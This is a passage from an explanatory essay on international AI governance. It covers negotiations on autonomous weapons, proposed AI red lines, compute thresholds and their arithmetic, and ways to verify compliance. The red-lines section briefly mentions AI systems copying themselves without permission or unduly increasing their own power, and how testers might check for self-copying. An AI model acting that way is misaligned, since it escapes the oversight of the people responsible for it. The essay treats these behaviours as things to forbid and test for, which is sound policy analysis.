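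Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally integrated with the missiles. Under the looser wording, equipment could count as part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of sensors and software that nobody had thought of as weapons. If Sari is right, the negotiators widened the scope by removing an engineering term.

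Other disputes had little to do with engineering. SIPRI reports that most states wanted to drop the word "lethal", while a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it. The final description refers to attacks that result in loss of life, but the chair explained that this depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore a rule confining these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Such targets stay military, whereas a bus carrying soldiers may be full of civilians an hour later. This expert legal advice would have constrained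 armies far more than a clause on data sets.

Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which inspectors would probably need to check how autonomous a weapon is.

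In November the review conference had to decide what to do with this work. More than seventy states had said they were willing to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. Because the conference decides by consensus, a few opponents could block the proposal, and Russia had already said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

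The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the resulting rules could be binding or optional. States therefore have two more years to keep, weaken or delete the technical terms, which may not end up in a treaty.

### Red lines

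Scientists and campaigners have proposed firmer rules for the most capable AI systems. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do but leaving them to choose the red lines. As of early December, governments have not agreed on any.

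The red lines that the International Dialogues proposed in Beijing in 2024 are more specific, but some are easier to check than others. Testers can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it copies itself without permission, though a pass would show only that it did not do so under those conditions. Another line forbids systems that can carry out cyberattacks causing "serious" financial losses, so negotiators would have to agree on an amount. A ban on AI that "unduly" increases its own power would be even harder to check because there is no accepted unit for power.

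Lawyers have suggested regulating how companies develop and release advanced AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that this process can be constrained in ways that others can verify and independently audit. An auditor can more easily check whether a company ran a required test than whether its model is safe, but a company could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology executives make international legal action urgent.

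### Where compute limits get their numbers

A limit on training compute has a clear unit, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. For a language model with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on *D* tokens (words or pieces of words), researchers commonly estimate the total *C* as:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

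Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap in 2023. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI, published a detailed draft agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, so the model in the example would use about six times the limit. It would also put any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which are widely used AI chips, under international monitoring.

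Sixteen H100s running at a realistic 40 percent of their top speed perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need nearly five years to reach the training limit.

The training limit is more arbitrary, as no experiment has found that danger begins at this limit or at the ones the EU and the United States chose. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Officials chose round numbers near the amount used to train the largest models of the day. The EU's figure was low enough to cover models like GPT-4, while the American one was above the amount used for any model then known. Scher and colleagues set theirs well below the amount used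 for the largest models of 2025 because they wanted to stop further progress.

### Why compute limits age quickly

Like the ozone treaty's weights and Gardiner's sediment rule, a compute limit uses something specialists can measure as a proxy for something governments care about, in this case what an AI system can do. Measuring compute is a technical task, but choosing the limit is largely political, as it was for the sediment rule.

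Scientists have revised some of the ozone weights, but the molecules themselves have stayed the same, and the sediment is similarly stable. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance, however, keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

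If that rate continues, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need an eighth as many in two years. A limit fixed at 10²⁴ operations would then allow models that would have needed 8 × 10²⁴ when governments agreed on it. Given the range of the estimate, this eightfold difference could be as small as about threefold or as large as 28-fold. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, so it may not apply well to newer methods.

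Even the ozone treaty's fast adjustment procedure would probably be too slow, because it takes at least a year, and in that time the compute needed for the same performance would fall by almost two thirds. Negotiators could write a schedule of falling limits into the treaty or let a technical body change the limit, as Scher and colleagues propose. The second option would give experts considerable power over an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which governments have seldom allowed.

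Training compute also does not reflect some sources of a model's ability. A small model can learn from the answers of a larger one, and a finished model can perform better if it computes for longer before replying. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain for fixed thresholds. The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Compute is better suited to that use than to a treaty limit, which would have to do more than filter.

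### Checking an AI agreement

Governments will want to know whether others are respecting a limit. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Checking compliance is therefore more like verifying a ban on biological weapons than detecting a nuclear explosion.

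In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The company would later hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If 1 percent of a company's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The method works only if inspectors have a complete list of chips and nobody has tampered with the recording.

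*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors, examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that the other side can check. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Earlier research includes methods that seem to fit each label. Inspectors and protected whistleblowers provide oversight, records like Shavit's offer a form of proof, and monitoring devices can be built into the chips or the data centre.

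The agreement on the options is useful, but it is between Chinese and American researchers, not their governments. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, as well as discussion with governments and industry. In a 2025 study for RAND, an American research institute, Mauricio Baker and colleagues found six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. They noted that some of the technology did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

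The seismologists ran worldwide trials of their network before governments signed the test ban, but no group of states appears to have run a comparable trial for AI. National AI safety institutes have tested models together, but those exercises covered how to evaluate a model and did not test whether a hidden one could be detected.

A trial would also be harder to arrange than the seismologists' trials, because a company's training records may reveal its most valuable methods. Governments could start with models whose design is already public. One team would train a model and try to hide part of the work, and inspectors from another country would try to find the hidden part.
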